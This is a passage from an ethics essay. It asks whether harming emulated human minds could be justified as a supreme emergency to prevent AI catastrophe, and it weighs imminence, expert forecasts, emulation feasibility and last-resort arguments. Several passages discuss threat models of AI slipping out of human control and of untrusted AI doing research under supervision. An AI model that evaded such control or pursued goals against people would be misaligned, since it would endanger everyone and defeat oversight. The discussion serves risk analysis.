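Gardiner thinks people should be suspicious of such arguments because they are convenient. The people responsible for most emissions have an obvious interest in believing they can delay cuts. He also warns that big research projects tend to continue once they start, because people want to justify what they have already spent and the new institutions promote their own work. Britain's bomber force is a good example.

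Emulation research is harder to defend than geoengineering research in one important way. Most of the harm from spraying sulfates would come from doing it on a large scale, so scientists could study the idea and still decide against it. Emma suffers during the research itself, even if nobody ever uses the results.

A developer might also try to avoid blame by paying the university to do the work. In *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, Gardiner (2013) considers the claim that desperate countries would be justified in altering the climate and that developed countries should therefore help them with research. He finds it unconvincing, and argues that asking only whether desperate countries would be justified hides other important moral questions. One such question is surely who made these countries desperate. A developer that paid for the university's experiments would still be responsible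 for the danger that made them seem necessary.

### Does the threat of extinction strengthen the case?

There is a good argument that an AI catastrophe is the right kind of danger. Walzer allows extreme measures to save one people, and extinction would destroy every people. In Benbaji's example of a small community facing extermination, the aggressor does not threaten neutral countries, so someone would survive to remember the victims and perhaps punish the killers. Extinction would leave nobody to do either. Someone who holds a further-loss view can also count the loss of every future generation.

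Svoboda, in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, gives some support to people who defend emergency measures as the best option available. Critics object that an emergency might be a genuine moral dilemma, in which even the best option is forbidden. Svoboda answers that it is controversial whether such dilemmas exist, and that believing in them may leave people without moral guidance in an emergency.

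Others would say that the doctrine of supreme emergency does not cover an AI catastrophe. Lund defends the doctrine as a narrow permission for nations fighting a just war to attack enemy noncombatants when that is the only way to avoid a disastrous defeat. A laboratory is not fighting a war, and its subjects are not enemy noncombatants. Waldron argues that restraint breaks down in Walzer's emergencies, but it need not break down in a laboratory, because the staff could still stop an experiment however dangerous the world outside had become.

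This is probably the better reading of Walzer. Without the war, the enemy and the enemy's civilians, his doctrine is little more than the general idea that a sufficiently terrible disaster can justify terrible acts. But a defender of the research could rely on that idea instead. It would be odd if Britain could be justified in bombing a city to prevent a Nazi conquest, but never in doing anything comparable to stop an asteroid from killing everyone, just because an asteroid has no intentions.

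## Whether the danger is imminent

Walzer also requires the danger to be close, and there are two good reasons for this. First, distant predictions are often wrong, so a general who can see tanks gathering at the border has better grounds for fear than one who predicts an invasion in twenty years. Second, a close danger leaves no time to wait. If the invasion is years away, diplomats may prevent it or the hostile government may fall, and then nobody has to harm the innocent.

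Whether AI is an imminent danger depends partly on whether "imminent" means that there is strong evidence of a catastrophe or that there is little time left to act. When an army is at the border, both are usually true. But people could have excellent evidence of an AI catastrophe that is decades away, or have to decide today about one that may never happen.

### Four readings of imminence

"Imminent" most naturally means close in time. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set the strictest version of this test in 1842, in a dispute over a British attack on a ship called the *Caroline*. He held that a state could strike first only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Walzer compares a strike under these conditions to throwing up your arms just before a blow lands. He thinks the test is too strict, because leaders who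 expect an attack often have days or weeks to agonize over it. No research program could pass Webster's test, since planning an experiment involves deliberation. But a loose test rules out very little. The English philosopher Francis Bacon thought that a just fear of imminent danger could justify a war, and he had in mind rulers who watch a neighbor grow stronger over many years.

A danger might instead count as imminent because it is certain, even if it is far away. The International Court of Justice allowed for this in its 1997 judgment on the Danube dams. It said that imminence means "immediacy" or "proximity" and goes far beyond possibility, but that a long-term peril could qualify once a state had established that it was "certain and inevitable." Hungary could not establish this for the harm it feared to its drinking water and to the plants and animals along the river, because much depended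 on how the operators would run the power plants, and the rules for this were not yet final. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of measurements after one of the dams was finished.

The committee was describing a danger that people could confirm only by creating it. AI may be similar, since nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves until someone has built one. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the Court did not apply the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should not wait for full scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. A court that applied it might have accepted weaker evidence from Hungary. But the principle is usually a reason to hold back from something risky, such as finishing a dam. It supports holding back from building dangerous AI much more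 directly than it supports experimenting on emulated people, whose suffering is also a serious and uncertain harm.

On another reading, the last chance to act must be imminent, but the disaster itself need not be. If a ship with a slow leak will sink in nine days but passes its last port today, the captain has to stop there. This reading preserves the point about waiting but not the one about evidence. A last chance to prevent a disaster isn't evidence that the disaster will happen, so the captain also needs good reason to believe that the ship is leaking.

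In his chapter on striking first, Walzer says a state may attack before an attack on it is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat." The other side must clearly intend to do harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He sets no time limit. His example is the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israeli ships, and its president had announced that if war came, the goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer considers Israel's first strike legitimate, even though he thinks Egypt probably did not mean to attack first. Egypt could leave its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long.

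However, Israel attacked the armed forces that were threatening it. Walzer's test concerns when a state may start a war, not when it may deliberately harm people who threaten nobody. If AI companies posed a sufficient threat, the test would at most support acting against those companies. It would not justify harmful research on emulations, who are bystanders.

### When human-level AI might arrive

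Forecasters know much more about when human-level AI will arrive than about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Many experts now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, within a few years. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

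In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that 2027 will probably bring an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive of their models.

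The AI Futures Project has changed its mind many times about when AGI will arrive. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which two of the group's members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving.

| When they made the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
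| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Then progress sped up and both men brought their dates forward again. Each also allows for a wide range of dates. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would be able to replace a leading company's human programmers. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that AI would reach this point by June 2027, 50 percent by January 2030 and 90 percent by October 2070.

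These revisions are a reason for caution, but not for assuming that the forecasters exaggerate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, greatly underestimated the pace of progress, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

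Human-level AI will probably arrive soon if nobody slows its development. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, and the November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. This matters for the certainty reading, because a danger that people could still choose to delay is not inevitable.

The arrival of AGI would not have to be a disaster either. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term. But if they are right, people have already lived through the arrival of AGI. The people most afraid of AI usually worry about a later stage, when AI systems improve themselves until nobody can control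 them.

### How likely a catastrophe is

In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher said there was more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that the estimate covers the next ten years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

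Many of their colleagues are worried too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a November 2026 survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But you can favor slowing down without thinking that a catastrophe is likely, just as you might stop a car over a 2 percent chance that the brakes will fail. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, within 100 years.

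Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems without understanding what results, so engineers cannot choose the goals a system ends up with. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals that leave no room for people, and that it would be able to achieve them. People would also have to solve the problem on the first real attempt, because a failure would kill everyone who could learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when this will happen. They compare it to an ice cube in hot water, which is sure to melt even though no one can predict the path of any one molecule.

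Some equally distinguished people disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for the same line of research. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Two months earlier, LeCun had told the *Wall Street Journal* that such fears were nonsense and that the AI of the time was less intelligent than a cat. Progress since then has made his comparison hard to defend, but it is still unclear whether more capable systems will have dangerous goals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues for slowing down because AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, though he still believes people can build it safely.

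The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, and astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and there is no established theory for predicting it. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and writing them as percentages can make them look like measurements.

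This objection is strong, but it also applies to low estimates. If nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent, nobody can justify one of 0.01 percent either. This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions, but doing something terrible to an innocent person ought to require knowing more than that experts disagree.

### A ten percent chance in ten years

Suppose that the Anthropic researcher is right and the chance of extinction is exactly 10 percent over the next ten years. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 1.05 percent annually, and the chance of extinction in the next month is less than one in 1,000. The danger is therefore not imminent in the way that an army outside the last town is. The risk might come early, since human-level AI may be only a year or two away. Even if half of it fell in the first two years, humanity would have a 95 percent chance of surviving them.

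The estimate also does not satisfy the certainty reading, because it implies a 90 percent chance that there will be no extinction in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would come closer, since they think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. But even they think people can prevent the disaster by not building a superintelligence. To satisfy the International Court of Justice, a state would have to establish that the disaster was inevitable, and it could not do this by citing a book that many experts reject.

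The researcher's 10 percent estimate does not show whether this is the last chance to act. The same figure could describe a danger that people can easily deal with in 2034 or one that they must deal with by next spring. To show that the danger is imminent in this sense, a defender of harmful research would need separate evidence of how much each year of delay adds to the risk.

Walzer's test for striking first requires an intent to injure, active preparation, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. There is plenty of active preparation. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believe that they could be close to automating AI research. Waiting may well increase the risk. But the companies do not intend to kill anyone, and the AI that might do so does not exist yet. Walzer says that only someone who is threatening you can put you under threat, "leaving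 aside the dangers of natural disaster." If the test did not require intent for dangers that nobody intends, the companies' estimate might pass, but the test would lose the part that stops people from treating every growing power as an attacker.

A defender could reply that 10 percent is more than enough when everyone's life is at stake. Ten percent of 8 billion people is 800 million expected deaths, more than any war in history has caused. This is a strong argument for spending a lot of money on AI safety, but it is circular as an argument that there is a supreme emergency. Walzer lets leaders judge by consequences only after a supreme emergency has overridden the ordinary rules, so they cannot use a calculation of consequences to show that there is one. Someone who rejects Walzer and believes in maximizing expected lives saved can avoid this problem, because their argument doesn't depend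 on his doctrine.

The reply would also make emergencies permanent. A 1 percent annual risk of disaster could last for decades, and people might claim that nuclear war or engineered diseases pose the same kind of lasting risk. Walzer makes a similar complaint about wars to preserve the balance of power. States are always gaining and losing strength, so a rule that let countries fight over every shift would produce one war after another.

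### What Britain knew and what people know now

British leaders overestimated Germany's strength in 1940, but they were wrong only about the size of the danger. Neutral observers could have confirmed that a hostile army stood across the Channel from England.

People disagree about whether the danger from AI exists at all. If the chiefs of staff had counted the aircraft correctly, they would have been less worried but still at war. But if researchers are wrong about how AI systems acquire goals, the chance of catastrophe might be close to zero or close to 100%. People also know roughly how conquest happens and what stops it, because countries have conquered their neighbors thousands of times, but they have no such experience of losing control of the world to a machine.

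The best warnings about Hitler came before 1940, when the danger was much harder to see, and people were wrong to ignore them. That is a good reason to listen to AI researchers now. But in 1935 those warnings justified building fighters and looking for allies, and even someone who was right about Hitler would not have been entitled to burn down Hamburg that year.

Walzer describes a closer precedent for research that began with a forecast. During the war, a group of scientists urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. Many were refugees from Europe, and Walzer thinks they faced a supreme emergency of their own. In November 1944 they learned the Germans had made little progress. The emergency was over, but the scientists had nearly finished their work and had no control over how it was used. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan.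 Albert Einstein said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger."

The scientists had good reasons for their fear, but they were wrong about how close the danger was. A laboratory that harmed emulated people because of a forecast for 2027 could make the same mistake. By the time it found out, it might have an emulation that other people wanted to use for other purposes.

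### When the last chance comes early

The best reply to all this is that extinction is irreversible, whereas Britain could lose France and still fight on. If people wait until the danger is obvious, the AI may already be too powerful to stop. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance in November 2020 that such a "point of no return" would come by 2030, which is different from saying that a catastrophe would happen by then. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that since the driver cannot see the edge, slowing down is not enough and the car has to stop.

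The reply is right about the closeness reading. If a disaster is irreversible and its causes take years to change, it would be foolish to forbid action until the disaster is a week away. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so people would have to start well before a superintelligence exists.

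But this uncertainty makes it hard to say when the last chance to act is. If nobody knows when it will be too late, the last chance might be today, or any day in the past ten years or the next ten. Someone who used this argument in 2020 could have used it again every year since. Walzer criticizes Britain's mining of Norwegian waters as a case of breaking the rules "at the first minute rather than the last," and we can't use an argument that works equally well on every date to distinguish the first minute from the last.

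There may also be no single last chance. Suppose that research begun now would reduce the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, and that the same research begun a year later would reduce it only to 9.2 percent. Waiting would lose 16 million lives in expectation. But four-fifths of the benefit would remain, and in that year people might learn that the risk is much smaller than they thought or find a harmless way to reduce it. Someone who judges only by consequences would still see the expected loss as a strong reason not to wait. Walzer, however, wants leaders to respect rights until the last minute, and a gradual decline doesn't identify a point at which they should stop doing so.

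In Häggström's analogy, the driver is also the one who should stop the car. The analogy supports restraint by the people creating the danger, but it is no guide to whether the passengers may push someone else out to lighten the load.

The reply is a more convincing case for early preparation than for harmful research. If emulations could help and would take years to develop, scientists might have to start improving microscopes and designing computers long before they knew whether the danger was real. This work doesn't require an emulated person, so the laboratory could postpone anything that might create or hurt one until it had much better evidence of the danger. Each harmful step would need its own reason for not waiting.

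If a catastrophe is likely in 2028, the danger is imminent by almost any standard, but the laboratory has hardly any time to build a human emulation. The laboratory may have enough time if the catastrophe is thirty years away, but others may then also have enough time to find another solution.

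## Whether the research could work, and in time

If a government bombs a city to stop a massacre and the massacre happens anyway, it has only added more innocent victims. Only stopping the massacre could have justified the bombing. Leaders can't know the result in advance, but they can ask whether they have a fair chance of success, and in 1940 British bombers hardly had one. A laboratory that harms emulated people to avert an AI catastrophe needs a fair chance too, because without one it will probably harm them and fail to prevent the catastrophe.

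Even when everyone's life is at stake, a tiny chance of success isn't enough to justify the research. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but almost any experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up something useful. Counting expected lives alone would therefore let anyone with a theory torment anyone else. Walzer gives no minimum chance of success, but Rawls requires substantial good and Primoratz requires very strong reasons, and both requirements rule out research that is very unlikely to work.

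A defender could fairly reply that a failed experiment, unlike a bombing raid that misses its target, may still help by showing scientists what to try next. But it will help only if they have time to try it.

### The virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly and said that a copy of a real fly's brain was controlling it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the connections between neurons). An earlier project, OpenWorm, worked with a nervous system of 302 neurons.

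The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it can't remember anything. Real synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Eon's model has no rules for plasticity, so the fly cannot learn, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress."

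Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that a brain model is accurate, because a network based on the wrong animal's brain can produce it too. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed that a neural network based on a worm's wiring could also move a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

Later in the year, scientists released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how developers soon had it playing video games and trading Bitcoin. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations and found that most of the ones with code he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. A virtual fly that appeared to play the game Beat Saber had trained on a single track and made little use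 of what it saw. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies," and denied that the virtual brains were conscious.

### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Scientists are far from being able to record the activity of so many neurons or map all their connections. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to see synapses was about one cubic millimeter. It contained some 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked the wiring of 104.

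Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the first complete worm map and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the same research, projects that the cost per neuron will fall toward $1 by 2030. It estimates that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost a few hundred million dollars and could happen within the decade. A mouse brain would cost at least $1 billion and a human brain at least $10 billion.

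Max Schons, who co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, suggests the late 2040s for the first human emulation, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. He does not expect AI to change this as much as people might think, because much of the work involves handling brain tissue, and the chemical reactions take a fixed amount of time. Schons and his co-authors have some incentive to be optimistic about the field, and the report discloses that one of them, Philip Shiu, owns part of Eon Systems.

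The most detailed assessment of whether emulation could help with AI risk is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo describing the field as of 2026. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* attributes the memo to djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong. The author used the AI model Claude extensively for the estimates and the writing, and calls many of the figures rough.

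The memo divides the problem into scanning a particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons work. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, partly because the methods that show synapses in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse again. Without the rules for how synapses change, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories.

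A frozen emulation, which can't form lasting memories, would be nearly useless as an alignment researcher because it would lose every idea it had. But it might still feel pain or fear, which don't obviously require lasting memories. So a laboratory could start wronging its subjects well before it had any prospect of learning what it needed from them.

Rules that are slightly wrong could be worse than no rules. Antidepressants, stress and lack of sleep all change how people learn and feel, and according to the memo, an inaccurate emulation might differ from the original person in similar ways. It could be "effectively drunk or insane." Such a person would be unlikely to give good advice about preventing a catastrophe, and the laboratory might have to create several people in this condition before it produced an accurate emulation.

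### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo estimates that a single human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, mainly because it would have to hold the state of 170 trillion synapses in memory. Renting 20,000 chips, the central estimate, would cost about $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The plan to upload alignment researchers and run them faster looks weak, since five times human speed is not much of an advantage when AI systems already work much faster than people.

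Running 50 emulations for a year would cost about $17.5 billion. That would not be a good reason to give up in a real emergency, because governments would pay far more to prevent human extinction. The number of chips is a harder limit. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, enough for 5,000 emulations if people used them for nothing else.

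On these figures, nobody could do what OpenMind does to Emma. The first stage of adjusting her goals takes about 10 million subjective years. If every AI chip in that forecast ran copies of her at five times human speed, the copies would live through 25,000 subjective years in total per calendar year, so this stage would take 400 years. A laboratory in an emergency would harm far fewer people than OpenMind, but it would also learn far less, because OpenMind made Emma useful through trial and error on an enormous scale.

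Engineers might cut costs by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation, which is known as distillation. The memo's author guesses that this could reproduce a person's next few seconds of behavior, but is much less confident that it could capture how someone's beliefs change over months. To generate the training data, the laboratory might also have to run the original emulation through years of experience, which could cause more harm before any money is saved.

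### The timing dilemma

The research can be defended as a response to an emergency only if the catastrophe is close enough to count as one but far enough away for the research to finish first. Many experts expect human-level AI within a few years, while Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s, about two decades later. Starting early wouldn't require harming anyone, because the preparatory work doesn't need an emulated person.

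A crash program might make emulation possible sooner. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal for one, which the dialogue's organizer calls "huge if true," and whether barcoding is holding the field back. Barcoding gives each neuron its own molecular label so that software can match up the pieces when it reconstructs the wiring. Even perfect barcoding would mainly solve the mapping problem, and scientists would still have to find out how synapses change over time.

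The most promising way to finish the research in time is to have AI do most of the neuroscience. The memo predicts that human-level AI will arrive before human emulation, and estimates how long emulation would then take with the AI's help.

| Work still to do | Time | What AI could not easily speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience | 3 to 12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature |
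| Emulate a mouse and compare it with a real one | 2 to 4 months | Each correction takes weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Tissue must go through weeks of chemical preparation |

Most of these steps have to happen in order. The author thinks the process would take about six months if almost everything went right, and more realistically over a year. A cautious team might want to test monkeys as well. People have often underestimated AI progress, so the work could go faster than this, but greater intelligence would not eliminate the time neurons need to mature.

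This narrows the gap from decades to about a year, but it depends on an AI to do the neuroscience. If people can trust that AI, they could ask it to work on alignment directly, and nobody would have to suffer. Otherwise, they would be relying on an AI they don't trust to build the mind that is supposed to protect them from such AIs.

The best reply is that some work is easier to check than other work. Scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a real mouse, whereas they may have no good way to tell whether an AI's plan for controlling superintelligence is sound. An untrustworthy AI might therefore do useful neuroscience under supervision. But the safety plan depends on whether an emulated person will still have the same values after a year, which is much harder to check.

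### How much a head start is worth

The year of work might also be done during a moratorium, an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI. The memo presents this as the strongest case for funding emulation, but sets aside whether a moratorium would make emulation unnecessary. The halt might collapse before anyone finished an emulation, so working a little faster could determine whether one was ready in time.

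To estimate the value of a head start, suppose the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month. An emulation takes *T* months to build with extra funding and *T* + *Δ* months without it. The funding matters only if the moratorium survives for *T* months and then collapses within the next *Δ* months.

The chance that it survives for *T* months is e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. If *Δ* is small, the chance that it collapses in the following *Δ* months is about hΔ. Multiplying these gives the value of the head start:

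V ≈ hΔ × e^(−hT)

To find the rate of collapse that makes this as large as possible, we take its derivative with respect to *h*, which is Δ × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT). This is zero when h = 1/T, meaning that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the emulation takes to build. Putting this value back into the formula gives the maximum:

V = Δ / (eT)

The author estimates that spending $100 million before human-level AI arrives would save about 0.3 months and the emulation would take 12 months. The head start is then worth at most 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent, and less if the moratorium is much stronger or much weaker.

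| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that a 0.3-month head start makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The money makes little difference if a moratorium lasts two months on average, because it almost always collapses before the emulation is ready, or if it lasts ten years on average, because researchers usually have enough time without the money.

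The memo uses 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It combines this with three guesses: a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10 percent chance that the world would manage a moratorium if they were, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if both are true and the emulations arrive in time. Multiplying the four numbers gives a reduction in risk of 3 in a million.

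That is the value of $100 million in early funding. The same guesses also give a rough estimate of the chance that the whole research program would work. Even if the moratorium never collapsed, there would be a 1 percent chance of a situation in which emulations helped, and in that situation they would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. The research would therefore have about a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

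These inputs are little more than guesses. Replacing both 10 percent chances with 50 percent would raise the overall chance to one in 40. Someone who judges only by consequences might accept even one in 1,000, because in expectation it is equivalent to saving 8 million lives. But in the other 999 cases the subjects would suffer and the research would make no difference. It is hard to call that a reasonable prospect of success, and it falls far short of Primoratz's standard.

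### Useful partial results

The research might help even without producing a complete emulation. Some people hope to combine the answers of many emulations that each behave like a person for only a short time, such as 30 seconds. A skeptic might ask what such a short-lived person could do that a modern AI system could not, since the AI system can work on a problem for far longer. The plan would also mean creating and deleting a great many people.

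Other partial results could be useful without any emulated people. According to the memo, any discoveries about how brains form values would come long before a finished emulation, and scientists can already interview living people and study them in experiments. If these discoveries are what alignment researchers need, they are a reason to fund neuroscience, but they don't help to justify tormenting Emma, because she would exist only after researchers had made them.

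### When half an emulation is worse than none

In 2026 one critic argued that research aimed at human emulation is likely to do harm unless it succeeds completely. The critic agreed that a faithful emulation could help enormously, since it might make itself more intelligent and then stop dangerous AI. But scientists will learn to emulate parts of the brain before they can emulate all of it, and AI companies could use those partial emulations to make their own systems more capable.

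The argument depends on progress being gradual. A brain has many kinds of components, and scientists could partly understand each one for years before they understood them all. The first useful discoveries would probably help a computer learn, while the details that make a mind reliably human might come last. The critic therefore thinks that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be bad, even though solving all of it would be great.

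Filling the gaps with machine learning would make this worse. Engineers who did not understand how part of the brain worked could train an artificial substitute until the whole system performed well. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else as the artificial parts increasingly determined its behavior. It could be very capable, but nobody would have good reason to expect it to keep human values.

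Others object that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The critic replies that this undermines the case for emulation, because the plan only makes sense if a human emulation would have some important ability that AI systems still lack. In that case, the researchers must put that ability into a computer before they finish, and other people could copy it. Secrecy might prevent this, but the critic doubts that such a large project could keep its secrets for long enough.

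The memo's author is much less worried about this. Of the major deep learning advances the memo lists, neuroscience directly inspired only two, the original idea of neural networks and a type of network for processing images. The author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about one day. That is reassuring about modest grants, but an emergency program would cost billions and might spend more each year than the $1 billion to $2 billion the author thinks the world now spends on relevant neuroscience. Its effect could be much larger, especially if the program worked.

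An AI safety researcher who replied to the critic agreed that a project to build human emulations would probably do more harm than good, but defended mapping whole brains. The researcher argued that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns, and that smaller studies have already measured most of what a whole-brain map could reveal about this. The map would be more useful for studying the deeper regions behind innate drives such as compassion. These regions contain thousands of small groups of neurons, and scientists carefully describe only about ten a year. Knowing how those drives work might help engineers build AI that cares about people.

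The critic was not fully convinced, and warned that people have often claimed that risky AI research would make AI safer. The exception still seems reasonable, because a wiring map alone doesn't run. But it doesn't help a defender of harmful research, because scientists make such maps from dead tissue, so the part of the program with the best safety case requires no emulated victims. Mapping would also be slow, since the researcher imagines a basic human map arriving around 2040 or later.

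If the critic is right, the program comes close to breaking Walzer's rule that leaders must not produce an even worse disaster. Read strictly, the rule might not apply, because causing human extinction sooner is not worse in kind than failing to prevent it. But Walzer allows leaders to break ordinary moral rules only to avert a disaster, so his exception does not cover research that makes extinction more likely.

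Stopping the research halfway could also leave things worse than never starting, because the laboratory might by then have helped AI companies and harmed its subjects without producing anything useful. Its directors could then use the argument to say that only a finished emulation would make up for the damage, and each new failure would give them another reason to continue.

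## Whether anything else is left to try

Even research that could work in time would be wrong if people could avert the catastrophe by less terrible means. A defender of harmful emulation research therefore has to show that it is a last resort. This is difficult because people might prevent the catastrophe without emulations, for instance by slowing AI down, or with emulation research that hurts its subjects less or not at all.

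### What last resort requires

Taken literally, a last resort is what you do after trying everything else. Nobody could meet that condition, because a government whose treaty talks have failed nine times can always try a tenth. Orend's rule that leaders must first try everything the ordinary rules of war allow has the same problem if read strictly, and the disaster might arrive while they were still trying the alternatives.

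It is more sensible to count only alternatives with a reasonable chance of success. If the stairs are on fire, you don't have to try them before breaking a neighbor's window to get out. But the harmful act has to meet the same standard. The guesses in the memo on emulation and the AI transition imply that emulation research has about a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who accepts those odds can't reject an alternative for having only a one-in-50 chance.

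The amount of wrongdoing also matters. Suppose harmful research would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point and a harmless project would lower it by 0.9 points. Most people would choose the harmless project. But if the harmless project lowered the risk by only 0.01 points, it would hardly be a substitute.

A defender might object that people could slow AI down and also do the research to reduce the remaining risk. But some risk will always remain, so on this reasoning harmful research would always be necessary. Walzer sets a stricter condition, which forbids leaders to attack the innocent while they have other means of fighting and winning, and he doesn't say that those means must be certain to win. If slowing AI down made the danger small enough for people to live with, the research would not be a last resort, even if it could reduce the danger further.

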